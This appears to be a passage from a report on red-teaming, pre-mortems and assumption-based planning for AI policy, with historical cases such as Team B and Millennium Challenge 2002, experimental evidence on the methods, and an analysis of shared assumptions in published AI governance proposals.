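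- Someone used a model to help make a biological weapon.
- The model's safeguards were weak, and the developer had released it against the advice of its safety staff.
- The board overruled the staff because the company had just passed its audit.
- The board took the pass as a verdict on the model, although the auditor had only checked whether the company was following its own safety framework.

The chain ends at the plan's decision to have auditors check compliance, not judge whether a model is safe. One remedy would be to have auditors list, on the first page of every report, what they did not test.

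A list of assumptions could easily miss this. The eight assumptions behind the law include one about what a company does after a bad audit, but none about what it does after a good one. People listing what the audits need to work have little reason to ask what happens once the audits seem to be working. The leader's wording matters too. If the leader had said only that the law failed, most people would probably have blamed incompetent auditors. A second round is worth running with a different failure, such as Congress overriding the law in 2028.

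A pre-mortem doesn't show how likely the failure stories it produces are, and a detailed story can seem more probable than it is. It also relies on what the participants already know, and none of them has spent a week working out how to get a company through its audit as cheaply as possible.

### Forms of strategy red team

The least demanding form is a devil's advocate, who argues that the plan will fail and explains why. The name comes from an office that Pope Sixtus V created in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends rotating the role and choosing someone who had little to do with writing the plan. It warns that if colleagues treat the exercise as a formality, they can become more confident in a plan that nobody has really tested.

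In another form of red teaming, the team plays the opponent or anyone else whose reaction matters. The ministry calls such a group a red cell. Taking the adversary's viewpoint can help planners avoid "mirroring", the assumption that an adversary thinks as they do. In 1941, American officials knew from intelligence reports that Japan's leaders considered an attack on the United States risky and doubted that they could win a long war. The officials inferred that Japan wouldn't attack, but Japan's leaders weighed the risks differently.

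In independent alternative analysis, a separate group takes the evidence behind a judgement and reaches its own conclusion. NATO uses "alternative analysis" more broadly, for almost any independent critical thinking meant to improve a decision.

The value of these exercises depends heavily on how the organisation sets up the team. The ministry's handbook suggests four to eight members, ideally six, because smaller teams lack variety and people in larger ones contribute less. It also recommends mixing experts, who can spot technical faults, with clever people who bring a fresh view because they don't know the subject.

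A team's access to information should depend on its job. A team that criticises a plan's reasoning needs the planners' documents and data. A red cell should know nothing about the planners' private intentions, since a real opponent wouldn't, and the handbook suggests putting it in a separate location. For example, a cell that plays an AI company should have the text of the audit law, but not a list of the violations the Attorney General plans to pursue first.

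Every red team also needs a sponsor, who sets the question, gives the team its authority and receives its findings. The handbook warns that an unscrupulous client can use a red team for a "hatchet job" on someone else's plan. Britain has an office that gives independent advice to the Defence Secretary, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023), a government blog post. Reporting to a minister partly protects such a team from the officials whose plans it criticises, but also makes the team depend on that minister's interest.

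According to the handbook, the sponsor must be prepared to accept the findings and act on them, which is good advice but hard to enforce. A firmer rule would require the planners to answer each finding in writing and give reasons for any they reject. The Illinois emergency management agency could publish its answers in the yearly report it must write from 2029.

Formal red teams are slow and expensive, and the 2021 edition of the handbook puts less emphasis on them than earlier editions. It encourages officials to adopt a "red team mindset" and apply quick versions of the techniques to their own work. That is sensible for an overstretched office, but it gives up the main advantage of an outside team, which is that its members have no stake in the plan. The handbook acknowledges that playing devil's advocate against your own plan is difficult.

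### Playing a developer that obeys the letter of the law

For the Illinois law, a red cell could play a developer that wants to pass every audit at the lowest cost without breaking any rules. Suppose the cell has six members, including a compliance lawyer, a former auditor and someone who has run safety tests at an AI company. A second group plays the state. As with the pre-mortem, the moves are invented.

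The cell starts by rewriting the company's safety framework to be as vague as the act allows, because the auditor will check whether the company followed it. For example, the cell could replace a promise to test every model for biological risks at three points in training with a promise to "consider appropriate testing", which is almost impossible to break.

The list of assumptions already includes the claim that the framework covers the dangers that matter, but presents it as something that may or may not be true. The red cell finds that the audits give companies a reason to leave some of those dangers out, because a company that promises more has more ways to fail.

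Next, the cell asks several audit firms for proposals and picks one that plans to review only documents. The cell uses its right to make the auditors read on its premises without taking notes, and fills the reading room with 40,000 pages.

The state then issues guidance that auditors need to test models, a shaping action that an assumption-based plan might recommend. The cell responds by offering the auditors two days with last year's model, and the players on the state's side have to decide whether that counts as everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The guidance looked like a solution on paper, but in the game it works for only one turn.

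The cell also calculates how much a violation would cost a developer. The maximum fine for a first violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that must be audited, so a developer in a hurry might pay the fine rather than comply.

The cell can show what the law permits, but its moves don't forecast what companies will do. Real developers employ people who want the audits to work, and some developers have reputations that a vague framework would damage. State officials who play a developer may also exaggerate its bad intent, which is a different mistake from mirroring. To judge how companies will act, the planners need players who have worked at one.

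### Team B: a red team chosen for its views

In the mid-1970s, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board believed official estimates were underrating the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. It proposed a rival analysis in 1975, but CIA director William Colby put it off. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to one in 1976. Three groups of outsiders, together known as Team B, examined the data available to the government's analysts. Two groups studied technical questions, and the third, led by Richard Pipes of Harvard, studied Soviet objectives.

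The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found that the technical teams had a useful exchange with the official analysts, but the objectives team mostly did not. According to the committee, the objectives team's members represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", which predetermined the outcome. The team also spent much of its effort attacking estimates from earlier years, although the agreement was to write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

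The board had helped select the teams. According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), Pipes handed out a letter from Robert Galvin at the objectives team's first meeting that explained the purpose of the exercise. Galvin sat on the board's committee for evaluating the estimates.

The official side made mistakes too. The agencies sent fairly junior analysts to debate prestigious opponents, and someone leaked a garbled account to the press.

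Three senators added views and disagreed about what had gone wrong. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate, and pointed out that agencies could already record their dissent in the estimates. Malcolm Wallop replied that for years the dissents had appeared only in small footnotes. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought the one-sided team was reasonable because its main job was to find out why earlier estimates had misled people, and the obvious candidates were those who had disagreed with the estimates. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased.

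Wallop also objected that the committee had refused to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. He argued that it makes little sense to assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. His criticism is fair, since a biased team can be right. Team B still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of Team B's report and argues that some of the faults the team identified still affect American assessments of adversaries.

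Moynihan's defence works if the team's job is to look for errors, because a one-sided team can find real ones and the planners can check each of them. But the members' agreement gives a president little evidence of what the Soviet Union is likely to do, because whoever picked them more or less arranged for them to agree.

A more balanced team might not have made the objectives exercise as productive as the technical ones. The technical teams had questions that data could help to settle, whereas the evidence on Soviet intentions allowed very different readings, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a biased team from the effect of a harder question. Even so, a foundation that campaigned for the audit law shouldn't choose its red team alone, and neither should a developer that lobbied against it.

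### Millennium Challenge 2002: an opponent who won too early

In the summer of 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command ran a three-week war game that cost $250 million and involved some 13,500 people in computer simulations and live manoeuvres. It was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a way of fighting that the command itself had developed (Myers 2002, *Millennium Challenge 2002*). The command also controlled the exercise and wrote the official report. Before it began, General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, promised "free play" and said the opposing commander could win.

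That commander was Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general. His side was called Red and the American side Blue. Blue issued demands with a deadline and rejected his attempts to open talks, so Van Riper decided to attack first. To give Blue less to intercept, he sent his most sensitive messages by courier and signalled to aircraft with lights. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that nineteen American ships, including an aircraft carrier, sank within ten minutes.

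The controllers counted only four ships as destroyed and let the game continue. Van Riper protested in U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which he wrote before the exercise officially ended. He reported that the controllers had chosen the number of losses so that Blue would have enough ships to carry on. He also acknowledged a modelling error in his own favour that had left Blue's missiles unable to shoot down air-launched missiles. When an expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile, the losses fell by only one ship.

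More restrictions followed. For part of the exercise, only Blue could start a fight on land at night. From July 29, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders to his chief of staff. These included orders to switch on Red's air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. Later, the controllers had Red surrender two islands because Blue didn't have the forces to take all four. They also stopped Red from using chemical weapons, first because this didn't suit the personality of the general Van Riper was playing, and three days later because Blue's response would have required a higher level of secrecy.

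At a September 2002 press briefing (U.S. Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*), Kernan replied that an opposing force can think freely without being "unconstrained". Congress had required live forces, and some equipment was available only briefly because of operations that followed the September 11 attacks. Micah Zenko, who interviewed most of the senior officials involved for a book on red teams, argued in War on the Rocks that popular accounts rely too much on Van Riper's view. He blames Congress's demands, confusion about the objectives and unclear lines of authority. He also told Jones that restoring the fleet was justified if the exercise needed it. About a fifth of the participants were in live exercises that couldn't have been realistic without the carrier group.

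The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) was more critical. It compared the exercise with the Japanese navy's war game before Midway, in which umpires cancelled the sinking of Japanese carriers. It also doubted that many live troops could have taken part in the exercise.

Restarting the game after the first attack was defensible, since the exercise cost $250 million and a second attempt can teach people something. But once the controllers scripted the rest, they could not treat the results as evidence that the command's ideas would work against an opponent free to choose its own moves. Van Riper made this objection at the time, and it holds despite the shortage of equipment and the demands of Congress.

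It is less clear whether the command ignored the findings. Myers, one of its analysts, wrote that most participants judged the exercise a success. According to Jones, the official report called the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful". Van Riper's report stayed secret until 2024, when the Pentagon released part of it, eleven years after Jones's request.

However, Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. The command held back a way of analysing an enemy and a way of combining military with other pressure. Van Riper had criticised both, but Kernan said they needed more development and better tools. He didn't mention the sunken fleet in his prepared remarks.

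If the red cell in an exercise on the audit law shows in the first hour that a vague framework defeats the audit, the organisers may reasonably ask everyone to assume a specific framework so that they can test the rest of the law. Their report should still record that the audit failed under a vague one.

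## Experiments on whether the methods improve plans

Millennium Challenge shows that an opposing team can find a serious weakness, but one war game can't show how often that happens, or whether a careful officer would have found the same weakness by reading the plan. To learn that, researchers have to give similar plans to several groups, ask only some of them to use the method, and compare the results. They have run such experiments for decades with devil's advocates, but far less with pre-mortems and hardly at all with assumption-based planning.

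### The 30% figure

As Collins explains in *The premortem*, 1989 research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen. Those who treated the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Writing about pre-mortems often repeats the 30% figure. Klein misreported the finding when he wrote that prospective hindsight (imagining that an event has already happened) "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

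The researchers would have needed to know the true causes of the event to count correct reasons. A team that would otherwise have listed ten reasons why an audit law failed might now list thirteen. The extra three could be the ones that matter, or one of them could be far-fetched. A longer list is somewhat more likely to contain the real cause, so the result is mildly encouraging, but it falls far short of showing that foresight improved by 30%.

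Klein's version has spread. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), a guide for people who design machine-learning systems, repeats it, including the word "correctly". *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) has nearly the same passage without "correctly", but it still claims a 30% gain in ability, and it cites both the 1989 study and Klein, which makes one finding look like two. Miller, who led an outside red team that reviewed concepts and strategies for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007, was more careful in a piece for the Atlantic Council, claiming only that people generally find it easier to think of plausible reasons for a failure if they imagine it has already happened.

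### Lower confidence and better lists

In 2010, Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the pre-mortem by having 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu. The students were split among five conditions, including one group that listed the plan's pros and cons, one that listed only cons, and a pre-mortem group that imagined the plan had already failed. According to Collins, the pre-mortem reduced students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. The students then wrote down solutions, and confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

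Veinott and colleagues mainly measured confidence, which is weak evidence of whether the lockdown plan was good. People tend to be overconfident about their plans, so a fall in confidence is usually welcome, but if this plan was sound, the students who lost the most faith in it made the biggest mistake. The recovery in confidence is also hard to interpret. The students may have fixed the plan, or they may just have felt better for having written something down. Officials who finish a pre-mortem on an audit law with a page of remedies could easily feel reassured just by having written it.

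Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, found a similar fall in confidence among 53 students. The plan was an email from the university's IT department saying that there might have been a security breach and giving everyone five days to change their passwords. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and others did an unrelated task. Only the pre-mortem group differed in confidence from the group that did the unrelated task. The effect was large (0.81 standard deviations), but with about 18 students in each group the true size could be very different. In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the pre-mortem alone or together made no detectable difference. These results may not apply to an arms treaty, which is a very different kind of plan from a password reset.

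In a more demanding test, published in 2016, Gallop and colleagues randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, so that it would go off near its target. A panel of senior faculty members scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique a team had used. Risks that scored above 70 on both counted as "quality" risks.

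According to Collins, the pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. Gallop and colleagues had taken the scenario from a real project, so the panel could also check whether the teams spotted the dangers that had surprised the people who worked on it. The pre-mortem teams did better on that measure too.

This is the best evidence that pre-mortems improve what a team produces. The participants knew the work, the comparison was with a technique that people actually use, and the judges had part of an answer key. But 101 people in teams of four to six make only 17 to 25 teams, and people in the same team influence one another, so the effective sample is smaller than 101. The teams also didn't have to build the fuse. In Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the pre-mortem came out ahead in three of the hypothesis tests,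 but not on every measure.

*Premortem light* (2016) describes an experiment by researchers at Michigan Technological University in which people carried out the plans they made. The participants, 48 members of the university's officer training corps, worked in small teams on six unfamiliar outdoor challenges. Each team used a short pre-mortem before half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan before the other half. With the pre-mortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one idea less often and made fewer errors, without taking longer overall. A fuller analysis a year later, with 52 cadets, also showed fewer fouls and less fixation.

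This experiment measured performance, which matters more than confidence or the length of a list. Cadets find out within minutes if their plan was bad, and the obstacle course doesn't change in response to the plan.

Some of the benefit may come just from telling people to look for problems. Two further experiments at Michigan Tech compared the pre-mortem with an exercise in which people imagine the worst case. In one, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task. The number of reasons or solutions they produced did not differ significantly between the two exercises, although the kinds of reasons did. In the other, 82 people evaluated a complicated plan that was new to them, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons. The evidence for preferring a pre-mortem to brainstorming is therefore stronger than the evidence for preferring it to other ways of looking for problems.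 An agency that already holds serious worst-case exercises might gain little by switching to pre-mortems.

### What people do with the list

A list of dangers is useful only if the planners act on it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams (68 people) that were spending a year making video games. Each team rated its design, held a pre-mortem early in the project, and then revised its plan. Teams came up with an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One of the main worries was that the game was too complicated, with too many levels or branching storylines, but few teams simplified their game.

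No teams skipped the pre-mortem, so there was no comparison group and nobody knows whether the exercise helped. But the teams' behaviour is familiar, since it is easier to write "communicate better" than to cut a level that somebody wanted. The drafters of an international halt could likewise agree that their treaty covers more kinds of research than anyone can inspect, then propose more inspectors instead of a narrower treaty.

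Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, in *Problems with Premortems*, found a different problem in a pilot and three larger preregistered studies. The 2,345 participants predicted basketball playoffs, made fantasy football predictions, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons why. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. Participants could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

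The pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failure were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than their own skill or effort, which psychologists call self-serving attribution. They were also no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results.

People are sometimes right to blame an outside cause. A basketball fan can't do much about a star player's injury, so blaming it for a bad prediction is quite reasonable. Lack of control less easily explains the difference between imagined failure and imagined success, because the fan has the same control over the playoffs in both cases. Fans also have much less control over basketball than people have over their own health goals.

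The work appeared in the Academy of Management's proceedings in 2022. Participants thought individually about their own results, mostly with a little money at stake. A team might not accept "bad luck" as an explanation from one of its members, but a whole team can share the same excuse. The people who wrote an audit law may find it much easier to say that it failed because Congress overrode it or the next governor didn't care than to say that they set the fines too low. The Ministry of Defence's rule of tracing each failure back to a decision in the plan looks like a sensible remedy, but these studies didn't test it.

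Reports from organisations that use pre-mortems are more favourable. EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy site contractors, reviewed 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. The reviewers concluded that the technique was a far better way of identifying risks. Miller's red team, which carried out about two dozen reviews, reported that the team and the officials who requested the reviews learned something new from every pre-mortem.

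The Pentagon reviews are closer in scale to AI policy than any of the experiments. However, nobody randomly assigned projects to go without a pre-mortem, and people who use a technique for years tend to think well of it. "Something new" is also an easy standard to meet, since an intelligent outsider who spends a day with any strategy will probably tell the people who wrote it something new.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

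Most research on red teams is about the simplest kind, the devil's advocate. Experimenters usually compare three ways for a group to reach a decision. In devil's advocacy, some members propose a plan and others attack it. In dialectical inquiry, the critics must also build a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides then debate. In the consensus method, members talk until they agree.

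In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that two kinds of organised conflict, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, led to better strategic decisions than consensus. Schweiger and Sandberg offered an explanation in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (1989). Groups that used conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, while consensus groups did no better than theirs. This suggests that the conflict groups drew on what their members knew. An unstructured expert meeting about an audit law may therefore leave much of the experts' knowledge unused.

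In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989), rising middle managers did strategic planning over repeated sessions. Conflict again produced better decisions, and the groups improved with practice, but members accepted the decisions less readily than members of consensus groups did. This matters little in a laboratory, where the groups disband afterwards. But an international halt would need its supporters to stay committed for years, so a method that slightly improved the treaty but weakened their commitment to it could do more harm than good.

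Researchers disagree about whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy is better. In the 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, reports the opposite result from 25 groups working on a messy planning task, although the devil's-advocacy groups took longer to produce a plan. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a computerised business game. Dialectical inquiry left them in a better long-term position than either of the other methods tested, and they were more satisfied with it.

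There is more agreement that some organised conflict is better than none. Charles Schwenk had earlier combined the results of many such experiments in a meta-analysis. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, a later paper by Valacich and Schwenk, sums up past research as showing that both techniques improve on relying on expert advice without conflict. The researchers usually scored the quality of a group's answer to a business problem. The business game went further by calculating the consequences of each decision, but it used rules that its designers had written.

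Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist, asked whether an assigned critic works as well as someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of Nemeth's experiments. Participants discussed how much compensation someone should receive. They believed they were exchanging views with other people, but the experimenters had programmed all the other arguments in advance. Each participant favoured a low sum and learned that two others agreed. In some groups, a further member argued for a high sum, using the same words whether participants heard that this was the dissenter's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

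Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of solutions people produced, and varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. A sincere dissenter did better than every version of the devil's advocate, including one known to believe the assigned position.

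In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. That seems right. The drafters of an audit law can wait for the exercise to end if a colleague is only pretending to think the law will fail, but if the colleague means it, they have to change the colleague's mind or change the law.

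These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because Schweiger and colleagues compared assigned critics with no organised criticism, while Nemeth compared them with sincere critics. Together, the results suggest that an assigned critic is useful when nobody disagrees, but that inviting someone who opposed the plan from the start is better. For the Illinois law, that might be a lawyer who lobbied against it.

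Team B shows the limits of that advice. The members of its panel on Soviet objectives were sincere, but they all leaned the same way. Nemeth's experiments tested one dissenter facing a majority, not a whole team of dissenters writing its own report. The experiments on devil's advocates are also weak evidence about a red cell that spends days playing an opponent. Sincerity probably matters less there, because a loophole in a law is real even if the person who found it supports the law.

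### Training people to look for assumptions

Assumption-based planning has the weakest experimental support of the three methods. Dewar and colleagues conceded that no short-term test could prove its worth, and instead judged it by whether planners found it useful. By 1993, the Army's doctrine and personnel planners had used it and others were studying it. Dewar and colleagues wrote that its usefulness outside the Army was still an open question.

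*Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, a 2008 RAND study by Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues, including Dewar, applied the method to a more contentious field. In two sets of workshops, the team tried to use it to help groups with opposing views debate American counterterrorism strategies more systematically. Counterterrorism resembles AI policy in that experts disagree about the basic facts, opponents adapt and feelings run high. But the study was about the quality of the debate, so it could not show that the method leads to better strategies. People can learn exactly which assumptions divide them and still choose a strategy that fails.

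Two experiments have tested the method's central skill, noticing what a plan or judgement takes for granted. Freeman and Cohen worked with 43 US Army officers on assessing battlefield situations from incomplete and conflicting information. Their training taught officers to find hidden assumptions and judge how reliable they were. In scenario-based tests, trained officers gave more accurate arguments about an assessment than untrained ones. So people can learn at least part of this skill, and it improves their reasoning about a current situation. Assumptions about 2030 are harder to judge because nobody can check them yet.

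The other experiment compares the search for assumptions with an exercise a little like a pre-mortem. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with an AI-generated plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, one group picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

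People who looked for assumptions were significantly less likely to accept a faulty plan than people who asked "what if?", but participants rated the "what if" exercise as more helpful. This casts doubt on the test that Dewar and colleagues settled for, because participants' ratings favored the less effective exercise.

It is less clear whether looking for assumptions was better than doing nothing. In the simple comparison, the difference from the control group wasn't statistically significant. Ghosh and colleagues then ran a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and tasks. Its results reversed the order of the four groups' raw scores, making the assumptions group the least accurate. They also reversed the raw scores on task difficulty, making tasks with errors look easier than those without. Both reversals would make sense if the model had been predicting wrong answers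 instead of right ones. In that case, looking for assumptions more than doubled the odds of a right answer compared with the control group (1/0.45 ≈ 2.2). Ghosh and colleagues do not mention this possibility.

The experiment had other limitations. The experimenters assigned people to groups in rotation, but only 45 finished in the assumptions group, compared with 60 in the control group. If less patient people dropped out of the assumptions group, those who remained may have been more careful to begin with. The "what if" exercise was also a weak substitute for a pre-mortem, because nobody told participants that the whole plan had already failed. Participants could choose an assumption from a short list, whereas planners have to find the assumptions themselves.

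### From 45 minutes to ten years

Some of these findings should carry over to AI policy. A pre-mortem can bring out weaknesses that participants know about but haven't mentioned, whether the plan covers an afternoon or a decade. The experiments may understate this benefit, because students judging a stranger's flu plan have no boss to fear. They hold back fewer doubts than officials do, which leaves less for the method to reveal. But officials also risk more by speaking, and a laboratory study can't show which effect is larger.

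It is harder to say whether the methods can reveal something that nobody in the room knows yet. Gallop's judges knew what had gone wrong with the real torpedo, but no panel has that knowledge about an international halt. If AI experts scored a list of risks for plausibility, their scores would partly measure how closely the list matched their own opinions, and they disagree with one another, so a team could get a low score for naming the risk that turned out to matter.

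The experiments also mostly involved problems that didn't adapt to the plans, such as the flu virus in the lockdown plan and the cadets' obstacle course. Chinese chip buyers, by contrast, adapted to American export rules. A list of dangers that is excellent on the day of the exercise may be out of date within a year, and a team with a thorough list may be slower to notice that it is.

A direct test on AI policy would need an impractical number of plans. Suppose that half of all plans succeed and that a pre-mortem raises the share to 60%, which would be a large benefit for an hour's work. An experiment would need about 385 plans with a pre-mortem and 385 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers would also have to wait years for each result and then agree on what counted as success.

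Researchers could run a smaller test by copying Gallop's design with an old policy whose outcome historians know well, such as an arms treaty or a financial audit law, and disguising it so that participants don't recognise it. The judges could then count how many teams foresaw what went wrong. A foundation that funds AI policy could also choose at random which grant applicants hold a pre-mortem, and check a year later which ones had changed their plans. This would show whether people working on AI policy are better than game developers at acting on their own warnings, though not whether the changes were wise.

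Until someone runs such tests, planners should ask for more evidence for methods that take more of people's time. A pre-mortem takes about an hour, so the existing evidence is enough to justify trying one on almost any serious plan, but not to justify treating a plan as safer because it has been through one. A red team that takes six experts away from their work for a month needs a stronger justification, and at present most of it has to come from what such teams have found in particular plans.

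## Assumptions found in published AI governance proposals

Companies, campaigners and legislators publish their plans for governing AI, so analysts can search them for load-bearing assumptions without organising an exercise. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, did this with five American proposals. Their study comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They chose proposals that recommended concrete actions and came from different kinds of organisation:

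- *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (October 2023) mostly describes the company's own internal rules. OpenAI wrote it for a British summit on AI safety.
- *Zero Trust AI Governance* (August 2023) comes from three civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute. They want the US government to enforce existing consumer, competition and anti-discrimination laws against AI companies, and companies to prove that they comply with new rules.
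- *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by 24 scholars, recommends safety standards, reports to regulators, and licences for the riskiest models.
- SB 1047, a California bill, would have required large developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.
- The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (April 2024) is a short document by four US senators. They proposed that a federal body license models after testing whether they could help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

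### How the study derives assumptions

Narayanan and colleagues first broke each proposal into parts with four questions: why govern AI, what to govern, who governs, and how. They then checked whether the parts fit together, which led to three more questions:

- Which risks matter most, and who should have primary oversight? The answer comes from the "why".
- Can the people with tasks to do actually do them? This compares the "who" with the "how".
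- Would the tools achieve the goal? This compares the "why" and the "what" with the "how".

Narayanan and colleagues define an assumption as a condition that must be true for a proposal to be effective, and call it shared if at least two of the five proposals contain it. For example, SB 1047 called for developers to hire an auditor to check their compliance. Comparing the "who" with the "how" reveals the assumption that some auditors have the skill and access to do this.

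| Assumption | Proposals containing it |
|---|---|
| Disclosures by companies about AI development are useful | 5 |
| Developers, users and government need to share information | 5 |
| Safety and risk-management frameworks are necessary | 5 |
| Government has the talent for technical tasks such as setting standards | 4 |
| An auditing sector exists, with the capacity and access to audit AI systems | 4 |
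| Developers can turn general guidance into practice | 4 |
| Identifying and tracking risks before they cause harm is effective | 4 |
| Frameworks for reporting AI incidents are necessary | 3 |
| Preventing the theft or leaking of models is effective | 3 |
| A developer can shut a model down completely | 1 |

The proposals agree much more about processes than about techniques. Watermarking AI output, tracing harms to the AI systems that caused them, and monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power each appear in only two or three proposals, and not always the same ones. Narayanan and colleagues note that watermarking tools exist, though researchers dispute how robust they are. Most of the other techniques need monitoring systems, security or methods of investigation that nobody has fully developed for AI.

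Four proposals give most of the oversight to government, while OpenAI's gives it to industry, as one would expect in a document about one company's conduct. Only OpenAI's assumes that developers can best manage risks when they release a model. Only SB 1047 assumes that a full shutdown is possible and that a company renting out computing power can completely cut off a customer.

Narayanan and colleagues point out that some of the most widely shared assumptions look weak, though they do not judge the merits of the proposals. They cite research that found auditors insufficiently independent and audit standards badly scoped, and other research on a growing shortage of technical talent in the United States. The worked example of the Illinois law identified the same two problems, a shortage of auditors and a state that may lack experts. This overlap is mildly reassuring about the method because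 the two analyses started from different texts.

### Silence, timing and wording

Narayanan and colleagues make clear that a gap in their tables means a proposal does not mention an assumption, which is different from rejecting it. This fits awkwardly with their definition of an assumption as whatever must be true for a plan to succeed, because a plan can depend on an assumption without mentioning it. The 24 scholars, for example, recommend licences, and the study records no position from them on whether companies can prevent the theft of models. But a licence is of little use once a stolen copy is circulating, so their plan depends on theft prevention about as much as SB 1047 did.

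Counting only what a proposal addresses also favours assumptions its authors noticed. In the Army case, the planners had not written down the assumptions that turned out to matter. None of the 24 shared assumptions in the CSET study is about what developers outside the United States will do, although most of these plans could fail if the most dangerous model came from abroad.

The wording of some assumptions makes the proposals seem to agree more than they do. "Incident reporting frameworks are necessary" describes part of a plan, and the assumptions behind it are that companies will report incidents honestly and that someone will act on the reports. All five proposals rely on disclosure, but of different kinds. OpenAI planned to publish documents explaining how its models work and to warn other labs about vulnerabilities, while the senators wanted developers to notify a federal body before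 they started training.

Narayanan and colleagues left out the question of when to govern because the proposals rarely discussed the order in which things should happen. The study therefore doesn't show whether the proposers thought an auditing sector already existed in 2023 or expected one to exist by the time their rules took effect. Planners need a time horizon to judge which assumptions are vulnerable. If there are no auditors today, a law that takes effect tomorrow would be hard to enforce, but one that takes effect in three years may only need a training programme.

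The numbers also depend on judgement. For example, Narayanan and colleagues decided that SB 1047 put most of the oversight with government because it made companies liable for harm and had the state enforce the law. They don't report testing whether a second team, working separately, would have produced the same list. They also caution that the five proposals don't represent their sectors, so "four out of five" is weak evidence about AI proposals in general.

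### Several plans that need the same auditors

Narayanan and colleagues compare their approach with assumption-based planning. They carry out the first of its five steps and part of the second, and don't define signposts or hedges. But their main advice to policymakers is to invest in the conditions that many proposals need, which amounts to a shaping action.

An example with invented figures supports this advice. Suppose a foundation backs four different AI laws. Each law needs competent auditors, who have a 70% chance of being available, and has a 50% chance of working if they are. If each law drew on a separate pool of auditors, the chance that at least one law works would be 1 − 0.65^4, or about 0.82. If all four rely on the same pool and are otherwise independent, the chance is 0.7 × (1 − 0.5^4), or about 0.66, so the foundation has spread its money less widely than it thinks. If it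 pays to train auditors and raises their chance of being available to 90%, the figure for the shared pool rises to about 0.84.

This calculation assumes that the auditors could serve all four laws at once. Narayanan and colleagues warn that they may not be able to, since policymakers who adopt several proposals could overburden the people all of them rely on. Two laws can therefore both fail for lack of auditors, even if it would be safe to assume enough auditors for either one alone.

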